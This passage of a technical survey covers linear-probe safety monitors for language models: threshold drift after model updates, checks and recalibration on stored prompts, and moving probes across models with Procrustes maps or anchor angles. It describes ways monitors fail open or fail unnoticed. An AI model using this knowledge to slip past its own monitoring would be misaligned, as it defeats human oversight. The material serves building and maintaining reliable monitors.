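| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
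| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised to preference-tuned | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2 7B, preference-tuned to final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised to preference-tuned | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference-tuned to final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

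Two monitors failed closed here, flagging too much, and one failed open, flagging too little. In all ten fail-closed cases across both phases, the monitor caught more harmful prompts than before but also raised more false alarms. The monitor failed open after the Mistral chat update, which halved its detections. If scores are normally distributed, lowering them all by one standard deviation would reduce false positives from 1% to 0.04% and detections from 73.8% to about 36%, which is close to what happened. Because false alarms also fell, a developer who tracked only complaints about them would have seen an improvement.

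With T set for a 5% false-positive rate, five of the 18 monitors failed closed, and the one that had failed open at 1% did so again. Five others that had failed closed at 1% saw their false-positive rates less than double, as expected, because a shift has a smaller relative effect at higher rates. But a looser target doesn't always reduce the relative change. In the Qwen chat update, the false-positive rate was almost unchanged at the 1% target but fell by 30% at the 5% target.

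Neither the hardware nor the simplicity of the probe seems to cause the drift. When Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. Small neural networks used as probes failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 tests, and linear probes failed closed in eight.

### Why the two phases are hard to compare

The tests found eight failures out of nine when a base model was turned into a chat model (Phase 1) and three out of nine after later updates (Phase 2). They cannot establish that the first change does more damage, because the phases also differed in other ways. In Phase 1, both models received plain text and the probe averaged over all tokens. In Phase 2, chat models received their own chat format and the probe averaged over the user's message. The prompts differed too, and only Phase 2 chose its updates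 by a rule fixed before any results existed.

Changing only the token positions a probe reads can determine whether a model update raises or lowers its false-positive rate. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat more than doubled the rate when the probe averaged over the user's message, but halved it when the probe read the last position in the chat format at the same layer. The update also adds a default system message to the prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

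There is still some evidence that early training steps matter most. In Phase 2, supervised training of the OLMo-2 base model multiplied the rate by 5.9, while the four later steps in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 each changed it by 22% or less. But the supervised step also switched from plain text to the chat format.

*The Base Case*, a concurrent anonymous submission from October 2026 that Shire and Kim describe, found a similar pattern. It trained probes on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, and set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. Rankings held on other checkpoints, but the thresholds drifted. They drifted less after updates to a model that had already had post-training than after updates to the base model.

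### Ordinary prompts can hide a change

A monitor's false-positive rate can change little on one set of prompts and a lot on another. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, which kept the same input format, raised the rate on WildGuardMix by only 17%. On XSTest's safe prompts, which sound alarming, the rate rose to 2.2 times its previous level.

When an update does raise the overall rate, the monitor can flag far more of these prompts. At the middle layer of Mistral 7B, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the monitor flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0% after chat training.

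### Two numbers account for most of the drift

An update could in principle rearrange the scores in complicated ways. Shire and Kim tested whether a simple shift and stretch is enough to explain the changes. Their two-moment model takes the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁), and moves every old score s to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀.

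It then counts how many of the moved scores reach T. Unlike the normal-curve example, this keeps the distribution's original shape, including any unusually long tail.

They committed to their Phase 2 predictions before seeing the scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model's predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases. A version that used only the shift in the average was that close in 73.0%. Many of these cases are easy to predict because the rate barely moved. Among the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was within that margin in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. The change in spread therefore matters, and correcting only the average would leave many monitors away from their target false-positive rate.

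Developers can use the model to explain a change after an update, but not to predict which updates are dangerous, because it requires the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces.

A smaller experiment shows how an update can cause the shift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate across layers was typically off target by a factor of 1.6 with the general data and 10 with the safety data. At layer 12, the safety training had moved the average harmless activation a long way, nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction (88 degrees). Only 4% of the movement lay along that direction, but it was enough to raise the scores. With the general data, that share was about 0.1%.

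Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. This explanation is tentative because each kind of data had only one training run per length. The drift was greatest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400.

### Checking a monitor after an update

A check based on AUROC misses nearly all of this damage. Shire and Kim applied two of Duan's criteria to 156 combinations of update and layer from Phase 1. These criteria raise a warning if AUROC falls by 0.05 or more or ends below 0.70. On average, the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in about 103 of the combinations, but the criteria flagged only two.

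The same gap appears in malware detection. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of files and tested it unchanged on later months. As the files changed, its AUROC stayed at or above 0.9986, but a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate produced rates as high as 0.62%.

A better check uses the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. The developer runs them through the new model and finds the average and standard deviation of their scores. The check then compares the false-positive rates that normal curves would give before and after:

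G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

It raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The developer can also count how many stored prompts reach T before and after the update, or use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between the two sets of scores.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
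| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too sensitive to be useful on its own, because it also detects changes in scores that don't affect how many are above T. The direct count and the estimate do about equally well. The count is simpler and does not assume that scores are normally distributed, but at a 1% target it depends on about ten of every 1,000 prompts, while the estimate uses them all. With only 200 stored prompts, the estimate was better at separating damaged cases from undamaged ones.

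These percentages come from a sample in which two thirds of the cases were damaged. If only one update in ten were damaging, about half of the estimate's warnings would be false. These false warnings would matter little if the developer responded to each warning by recomputing the threshold, which takes one more pass over scores they already have.

Comparing the activations directly is less reliable. A standard similarity measure between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models was at least 0.993 at every layer (1 means identical up to rotation and scale), yet the false-positive rate tripled.

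### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

To restore the false-positive rate, the developer uses the stored prompts' new scores to reset T so that the target share of prompts scores at or above it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. Resetting T requires no new labels and no change to the probe or its layer. Across the nine Phase 1 tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

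A single re-set is less precise than these averages. For a true rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so keeping the error within a fraction r of p, with about 95% confidence, requires roughly

n = 4/(r²p).

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) uses this rule for security classifiers. Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within half its value takes 1,600 harmless examples, and estimating it to within a quarter takes 6,400. For a 0.1% rate, estimating to within a quarter takes 64,000. With Shire and Kim's 1,000 prompts, a monitor set for 1% could easily have a true rate from 0.4% to 1.6%.

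A formal guarantee is weaker still. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with m independent safe prompts and a target rate q, the true rate is at most

q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of scores. For 1,000 prompts, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the bound is 5.3%. Bringing it down to 1.5% takes about 74,000 prompts.

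Larger samples do not help if the prompts differ from the monitor's real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of curated instructions, but a linear probe for Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of prompts from real chatbot users. Alpman and Altun found that thresholds set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset flagged 27% of XSTest's safe prompts, even with probes trained on the model they monitored. Neither result involved a model update. *The Base Case* likewise found that resetting the threshold restored the target rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

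Berlin's method repeats this calibration with every release but covers the whole range of thresholds. It converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 to 0.1%. Software that uses the scores can then keep its old settings, such as alerting at 0.3 and blocking at 0.5, even though the raw scores have changed. In a test on credit-card fraud, false-positive rates on new transactions were within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. The test used one detector on one split of the data, so it shows that the conversion is accurate but not how it performs over a series of releases.

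All of this requires trustworthy inputs, because anyone who controls the update or the stored prompts can defeat checks that use no labels.

### A correct false-positive rate does not measure detection

Re-setting T on harmless prompts does not show how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches. On Aegis, the Mistral monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the chat update and 79.1% after it, but most of the apparent gain came from flagging far more prompts of every kind. After Shire and Kim re-set T, the monitor caught 35.1%, slightly fewer than before the update. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the re-set. In the other seven Phase 1 tests, detection after the re-set was close to its original level or above it.

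Weak monitors pass the false-positive test as easily as strong ones. When Alpman and Altun set thresholds on half of XSTest's safe prompts and tested them on the other half, every kind of probe flagged about 5% of the safe prompts, but the share of unsafe prompts caught ranged from 6% to 86%. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, re-setting thresholds on harmless prompts after harmful fine-tuning gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

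A monitor can have a high AUROC and still make too few detections, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found for agent monitors. The developer therefore has to measure the detection rate at the new threshold on labelled harmful prompts.

### Why realignment can miss the target rate

Realignment maps the new model's activations back to the old model's. If the map were perfect, the old threshold would work without a re-set. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on the nine Phase 1 tests, the nine Phase 2 updates and nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 after realignment.

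| Map | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Rotation only (Procrustes) | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

None of the realigned monitors failed Duan's AUROC criteria.

A map can preserve the order of the scores and still change the alarm rate, because it is fitted to minimise the average error over all activations, while a 1% threshold depends on a few extreme scores. Regression predictions also tend to vary less than the values they predict. If realigned scores had the right average but only 80% of the original spread, a threshold set to flag 1% would flag 0.2%, even though the order of the scores had not changed. This may explain why ridge regression did worse than a rotation, which cannot shrink the activations. However, Shire and Kim predicted the amount of shrinkage in advance and were wrong, so other errors in the maps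 probably contribute.

A simpler repair can fail in a similar way. Before scoring an activation, Shire and Kim's probes subtract the average of their training prompts and divide by the standard deviation. The repair is to recompute both figures on the new model. This kept the false-positive rate between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target when half the prompts were harmful, as in the probes' training data. With traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target. The old average lay midway between the two classes, but the new one was very close to the harmless prompts, so subtracting it instead raised the scores of all the harmless prompts. In eight of nine tests, recomputing the figures on this traffic was worse than leaving the monitor unchanged.

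## Carrying a probe to a model with a different width or depth

Choosing a new threshold helps only if the old probe still ranks prompts correctly on the new model. After fine-tuning it often does, because the new activations developed from the old ones. The activations of a separately trained model did not, and if that model has a different width, the old probe cannot produce a score at all.

### Why matching sizes do not help

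A probe from Llama 3.1 8B will run on Mistral 7B, which has the same width and number of layers. Bakker and Louizos (2026) exchanged ordinary probes between the two in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. On multiple-choice quizzes, the exchanged probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, while probes tested on their own model averaged 0.966. Probes for unsafe replies averaged 0.497 after the exchange. Individual quiz results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so some probes ranked the examples mostly backwards and others looked slightly useful by luck.

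The exchange fails because the training objective does not fix the axes of the residual stream. Suppose an engineer multiplies every vector written to the stream by a rotation matrix R, and undoes the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. After a small adjustment to the normalisation steps, the model produces the same text, but its activation is Rh instead of h. The old probe now computes w·(Rh), which has no fixed relation to w·h. The right weights for the rotated model are Rw, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

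If R is random, w and Rw are almost at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, an angle of about 89 degrees. By the cosine rule for rotated probes, the old probe would keep less than 2% of the separation between the classes.

Separate training runs seem to differ roughly by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random starting points. The rotation between two copies was statistically indistinguishable from a random one, and simply reordering the activation's coordinates did not explain it. After a single fitted rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy could reconstruct another copy's activations with scores of 0.85 to 0.99 out of 1. Llama and Mistral also differ in training data and design, so a rotation is unlikely to align them as closely.

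### Fitting a map between two models

One remedy is to estimate R. The developer runs the same unlabelled sentences through both models and records an activation a from the old model and b from the new one for each sentence, after subtracting each model's average. Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method, finds the rotation that minimises

Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − Raᵢ‖².

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ. The moved probe has weights Rw, so it takes no more compute to run than the old one. This method resembles the realignment that Duan used within one architecture, except that R need not be square.

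For example, the old model might have two numbers per activation and the new one three, with a linear map R that sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) to (1, 0, 0). An old activation of (2, 5) then maps to (5, 1.2, 1.6). The old probe w = (1, 0) gives the old activation a score of 2, and the moved probe Rw = (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives the new one the same score, 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.

Alpman and Altun tested such maps on all 30 ordered pairs of six chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They fitted each map on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives median AUROCs for probes that use the direction between class averages. The last column uses ridge regression, which allows any linear map instead of only a rotation.

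| What the probe separates | New probe on the new model | Moved with Procrustes | Moved with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Unsafe and alarming-but-safe prompts (XSTest) | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.738 |
| Hard and easy maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.757 |

The moved probe detects harmful requests nearly as well as a new one. At a false-positive rate of about 5% on XSTest, it caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for a new probe.

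The developer also has to decide which layers of the two models to pair. Alpman and Altun read every model at 60% relative depth, which pairs layer 22 of Qwen3-4B with layer 29 of Gemma 4 12B. In the first twelve pairs they tested, reading both models at 50% instead lowered the moved probes' AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.824 to 0.667. New probes fell only from 0.873 to 0.808, so a layer that is adequate for a new probe can be a bad choice for a moved one.

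### Why simpler maps and simpler probes move better

With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in the new model's activations on held-out sentences, compared with 41% for a Procrustes rotation with the best overall scaling. Probes transferred with Procrustes still performed better on the four tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.891 against 0.870 for ridge regression.

Alpman and Altun attribute this to the SQuAD sentences. A quarter of the directions account for 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD activations, so ridge regression concentrates on those directions and shrinks the others. But 39.6% of the maths probe's squared weight lies outside that quarter. A rotation cannot shrink any direction it maps, so it keeps more of the information the probe uses.

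The choice of probe also matters. Logistic regression gives extra weight to directions in which the activations vary little, because a small difference between classes is easy to detect there. Suppose two classes differ by 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.1 along another with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each direction alone separates the classes by one standard deviation. A probe that adjusts for variance gives the directions weights of 1 and 10, which is the best choice in the old model and separates the classes by 1.41 standard deviations.

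Now suppose the map gets the first direction right but sends the second to an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 1. The weight of 10 then multiplies pure noise, so the separation falls to 0.10. A probe along the line between class averages has weights of 1 and 0.1. Its separation starts lower, at 1.01, but is still 0.995 after mapping.

Real models show a milder version of this. Directions with more variance aligned better in all 30 pairs. In the first twelve pairs, the XSTest probe based on class averages scored 0.970 after the move, against 0.911 for logistic regression. Henry found that logistic regression was the better classifier within a single model, so the best probe for the old model may not be the best one to move. In a prompt-injection test, however, logistic regression scored higher than class averages after the move (0.835 against 0.781).

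The choice of sentences used for fitting also mattered in that test. When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with 600 texts drawn from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages, the logistic regression's AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.944. Using more than eight times as many SQuAD sentences raised it only to 0.913.

### Where maps work less well

A map between two models' activations cannot correct labels that describe the old model's behaviour. On Alpman and Altun's sycophancy task, pairs of models agreed on only 78% of the labels on average. Among probes based on class averages, new probes had an AUROC of 0.78 and probes moved from another model had 0.71. With logistic regression, the AUROC was 0.82 for new probes and 0.62 for moved ones.

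Probes may also be harder to move between small models. In an informal experiment described on a forum, a researcher fitted linear maps on 10,000 general texts and used them to move probes from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The moved probes identified sports news with 71% accuracy and toxic text with 64%, but did no better than chance on the sentiment of film reviews. Probes moved between Llama models with one and three billion parameters identified sports news with 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of a newly trained probe.

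This evidence is weaker than Alpman and Altun's 30 pairs, because the probe tests covered only one pair of models from different families and measured accuracy instead of AUROC. Still, results from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters may not hold for much smaller ones. Size does not rule out a good map within a family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe moved from Pythia-70M to the wider Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

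### Describing an activation by its angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map by describing each prompt by how it compares with a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors, inside the same model. The method builds on relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, and has four steps.

First, the developer joins the activations from all L layers into one long vector,

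g(x) = (h₁, h₂, …, h_L).

For Llama 3.1 8B this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Second, the developer does the same for k anchors a₁ to a_k, taken from the prompts used to train the probe, and stores the results. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for quizzes and mathematics and 600 for safety. Third, the developer computes the angle between the new prompt and each anchor:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

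Fourth, the developer trains an ordinary linear probe on the k angles, with the score w·r + b.

To move the probe, the developer runs the same anchors, in the same order, through the new model and computes the angles there. The weights w and the offset b stay the same. The new model can have any width or depth, because its long vector reduces to k angles. Moving the probe requires no labels from the new model and no access to the old model's activations, but the developer must have the anchor prompts.

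A rotation leaves the angles between vectors unchanged, since (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v. If two models differed only by a rotation at each layer, the moved probe would give exactly the same scores. Real models also differ in other ways, so the method depends on how similarly the two models arrange the anchors.

Bakker and Louizos tested that similarity by hiding which anchor was which and matching 600 anchors between two models using only their distances to one another. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. For anchors from Toxic-chat, a set of real chatbot conversations, they matched 47% correctly between models in the same family and 5% between models from different families.

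*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a related method. It projects each activation onto the activations from 300 shared prompts, which also gives models of different widths a common set of coordinates.

### The layers that dominate the angle

Joining all the layers spares the developer from choosing one, but the layers do not count equally. Let cos_l be the cosine between the prompt's activation h_l and the anchor's activation a_l at layer l. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so

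cos(g(x), g(a)) = Σ_l ‖h_l‖ ‖a_l‖ cos_l / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖).

If the two activations at each layer have the same length n_l, this becomes

Σ_l n_l² cos_l / Σ_l n_l²,

which is an average of the layers' cosines, weighted by squared length. (If the lengths follow different patterns across layers, the weights add up to slightly less than 1.)

If three layers have activation lengths of 1, 2 and 10 and cosines of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the cosine of the joined vectors is 0.87, and the third layer has 95% of the weight. If the developer first rescales every activation to length 1, the cosine is the plain average of the three, 0.47.

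Activation vectors in many transformers get longer with depth, so without rescaling, the method may rely mostly on late layers. If activation length grows differently in two models, the method will also emphasise different depths in each, which makes their angles harder to compare. Bakker and Louizos do not rescale. When Alpman and Altun applied the method to their own four tasks, rescaling each layer raised the median AUROC of moved probes from 0.712 to 0.735.

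### How well anchored probes transfer

Bakker and Louizos moved probes among six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for the quiz and safety tasks, and among four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters for mathematics. The quiz probes use the last token of the prompt to predict which of two answers is correct. The safety probes use a model's reply to predict whether Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labels it unsafe. The mathematics probes use the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether it will be correct.

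The table gives AUROCs. "Average source" is the mean over all the models a probe could come from. "Selected source" is the probe that did best on the other labelled models, so choosing it requires no labels from the new model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Moved, average source | Moved, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
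| Quiz: MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Quiz: TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe replies: BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies: Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics: MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Bakker and Louizos summarise such results as the share of an anchored probe's AUROC above 0.5 that remains after the transfer. With a selected source, the share was 85% for safety, 88% for mathematics, 91% for correct quiz answers and 99% for predicting which answer the model would choose. The last figure is the least relevant to safety, because those probes read the activation just before the model writes its choice.

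A developer with only one old model cannot choose among source models, so should expect average results. On BeaverTails, the average source model kept about 69% of the above-chance AUROC, compared with 81% for a selected one. Much of that gap comes from Mistral 7B, whose probe scored 0.429 on Llama 3.1 8B, although the Llama probe scored 0.829 on Mistral. Staying within a model family helped less than one might expect, with an average AUROC across both safety datasets of 0.849 within a family and 0.808 between families.

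The safety probes did worse when the prompts changed along with the model. With a selected source, a probe trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat in a new model, and one trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on BeaverTails.

### Moving between small and large models

If a probe from a small model works on a large one, a developer can do most of the work cheaply. Bakker and Louizos tested this with three Llama models on MMLU questions with two possible answers:

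| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

On the 70B model, the probe from the 1B model performed nearly as well as the 70B model's own probe, and far better than it had on the 1B model. Probes moved from larger models to the 1B model performed at chance.

The models' accuracy on the questions may explain both results. Across 36 combinations of model and quiz, the more often a model answered correctly, the better other models' probes worked on it, with a rank correlation of 0.976. On two-answer TruthfulQA, other models' probes did worst on Llama 3.2 3B, which answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. They averaged 0.464, although the model's own probe worked well.

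That pattern would arise if the moved probes mostly detect which answer the model is about to choose. An accurate model usually chooses the correct answer, so such a probe appears to detect truth, but it would fail in an inaccurate model. Bakker and Louizos do not test this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a probe for harmful requests would also work when moved from a 1B model to a 70B model.

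### Losses at low false-positive rates and on new families

The losses are larger when the false-positive rate is fixed. At a fairly loose rate of 10%, anchored probes on their own model caught 82% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. Moved probes with a selected source caught 64% and 53%. These figures assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% on the new model, so they exclude any further loss from reusing the old threshold.

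Results were worse on three models that were not used to train or select the probes. The table gives the AUROC of the moved probe, then that of an anchored probe trained on the new model.

| New model | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.792 / 0.951 | 0.876 / 0.896 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 / 0.856 | 0.726 / 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 / 0.852 | 0.669 / 0.731 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. Only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe, so a test set of 200 would contain about two to ten unsafe ones. On Toxic-chat, 9% to 12% were unsafe, and the moved probes still lost a good deal of performance on Gemma and some on GPT-OSS.

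The clearest failure was in mathematics. On GPT-OSS-20B, the moved probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was available in the same kind of coordinates, but the old weights could not extract it. Quiz probes moved to GPT-OSS worked well, averaging 0.944.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts routing may have contributed, but they cannot separate its effect from that of other differences. Running GPT-OSS with medium reasoning effort may also have contributed. If its first 128 tokens were preliminary reasoning, the probe was applied to a different kind of text from the worked solutions it was trained on.

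### Anchors compared with maps, and after updates

In Alpman and Altun's tests, a Procrustes map outperformed anchored coordinates. Its median AUROC was 0.820 against 0.712 with logistic regression, and 0.878 against 0.706 with class averages. The map also needs only one layer, while their anchored version read every layer and stored 148 megabytes of anchor activations.

The comparison may understate how well anchors can work. Alpman and Altun used neutral SQuAD sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos used the probe's own training prompts, which are closer to the inputs the monitor will receive. Alpman and Altun were also testing a rival to their own method. A developer who can run both models has good reason to try a map first. Anchors are more useful when the old model is no longer available but its probe and anchor prompts still are.

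Anchors also made probes more robust to updates of the same model. In the refusal fine-tuning tests mentioned earlier, Bakker and Louizos's ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. Anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.03 to 0.04 on Qwen2.5-3B and at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Joining the layers seems to matter here. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.130 on the 7B model, more than the ordinary probes did. Bakker and Louizos did not test an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit comes from the anchors.

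### Why a failed move goes unnoticed

A probe that fails after being moved still produces scores, and their distribution can look normal. In the earlier ten-prompt example, the harmful prompts scored 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the AUROC was 0.96. If they had instead scored −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the harmless prompts had taken the other five scores, the set of ten scores would be unchanged but the AUROC would be 0.40, so telling the two cases apart requires labels.

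You can't detect the failure from the false-positive rate either. In Alpman and Altun's threshold test, the weakest probes were moved anchored probes with logistic regression, which flagged safe prompts at the intended rate but caught only 6% of unsafe ones.

Comparing the two models' activations does not reliably predict how well a moved probe will work. Bakker and Louizos measured how closely pairs of models agreed on the distances between anchors. This agreement had a correlation of only 0.15 with the moved probes' AUROC, with a 95% interval that included zero. In Alpman and Altun's tests, ridge regression's better fit did not predict transfer. The angle between the moved probe and a new one can also mislead. On the maths-difficulty task, the cosine between the two probes was only about 0.13, yet the moved probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

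Testing the moved probe on 50 harmful and 50 harmless labelled examples would catch a complete failure. A probe at chance has an AUROC of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.06, so a developer could easily distinguish it from one at 0.85. But those 100 labels may also be enough to train a replacement. In Alpman and Altun's four tasks, the moved probe was only as good as a new probe trained on between 4 and 57 labels.

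Labels can be much harder to collect when the monitor reads replies, because unsafe replies are rare. At the 1% to 5% rates on BeaverTails, finding 50 would mean checking 1,000 to 5,000 replies from the new model.

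## Reading every layer, and the cost of a new probe for each model

A developer with labelled examples can train a new probe on the new model instead of moving the old one. The developer then has to choose a layer again, unless the probe reads every layer. The developer also needs to know how many labelled examples are enough, which Wu and Wei have tried to predict from model size.

### How Anthropic's all-layer probe works

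For the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector per token. With L layers, the score for a token is

z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b.

A linear probe that reads all L layers is the sum of L single-layer probes trained together. Training can give tiny weights to a layer that carries no signal. It can also subtract one layer from another. For example, w·h₂₀ − w·h₁₀ measures only what layers 11 to 20 added along w.

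Extra layers help less when their errors are correlated. Suppose two layers each separate the classes by two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If their errors are independent, adding the two scores raises the AUROC to 0.98. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the AUROC only rises to 0.93. Neighbouring layers of a residual stream have much in common, so they are probably closer to the second case.

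Anthropic's probe also has to score a reply while the model is writing it, although the labels describe whole conversations. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens at each position and weight that position's loss in proportion to the exponential of the average. A position with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. As a result, the harmless opening of a harmful conversation has almost no effect on training, but confident false alarms are still penalized heavily.

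Cunningham and colleagues tested how many layers a probe should read, using about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and every version with fewer layers did worse. They tested only one model, so the size of the benefit may differ for other models.

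Reading every layer adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

### The probes in Anthropic's and Google's systems

In production, Anthropic's probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every conversation. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation too. The final score is

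0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic ran this system alongside live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It cost about an eighth as much to run as an earlier two-stage version whose first stage was a small language model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

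Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead read a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and concentrated on how to combine information across tokens. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which may occupy a small part of a very long prompt. If 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.95, and a probe that averages over the prompt misses the request. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Anthropic's probe similarly smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens and flags a conversation if the smoothed score passes the threshold at any point.

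One practical reason to read a single layer is that it takes less memory. At a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, the activations for a 100,000-token prompt take up 0.8 gigabytes per layer, or 26 gigabytes for 32 layers. Kramár and colleagues found that, even with one layer, training on long prompts took more than ten times as many resources as training on short ones. Cunningham and colleagues recomputed activations during training instead of storing them, which they found faster than moving saved ones in and out of memory.

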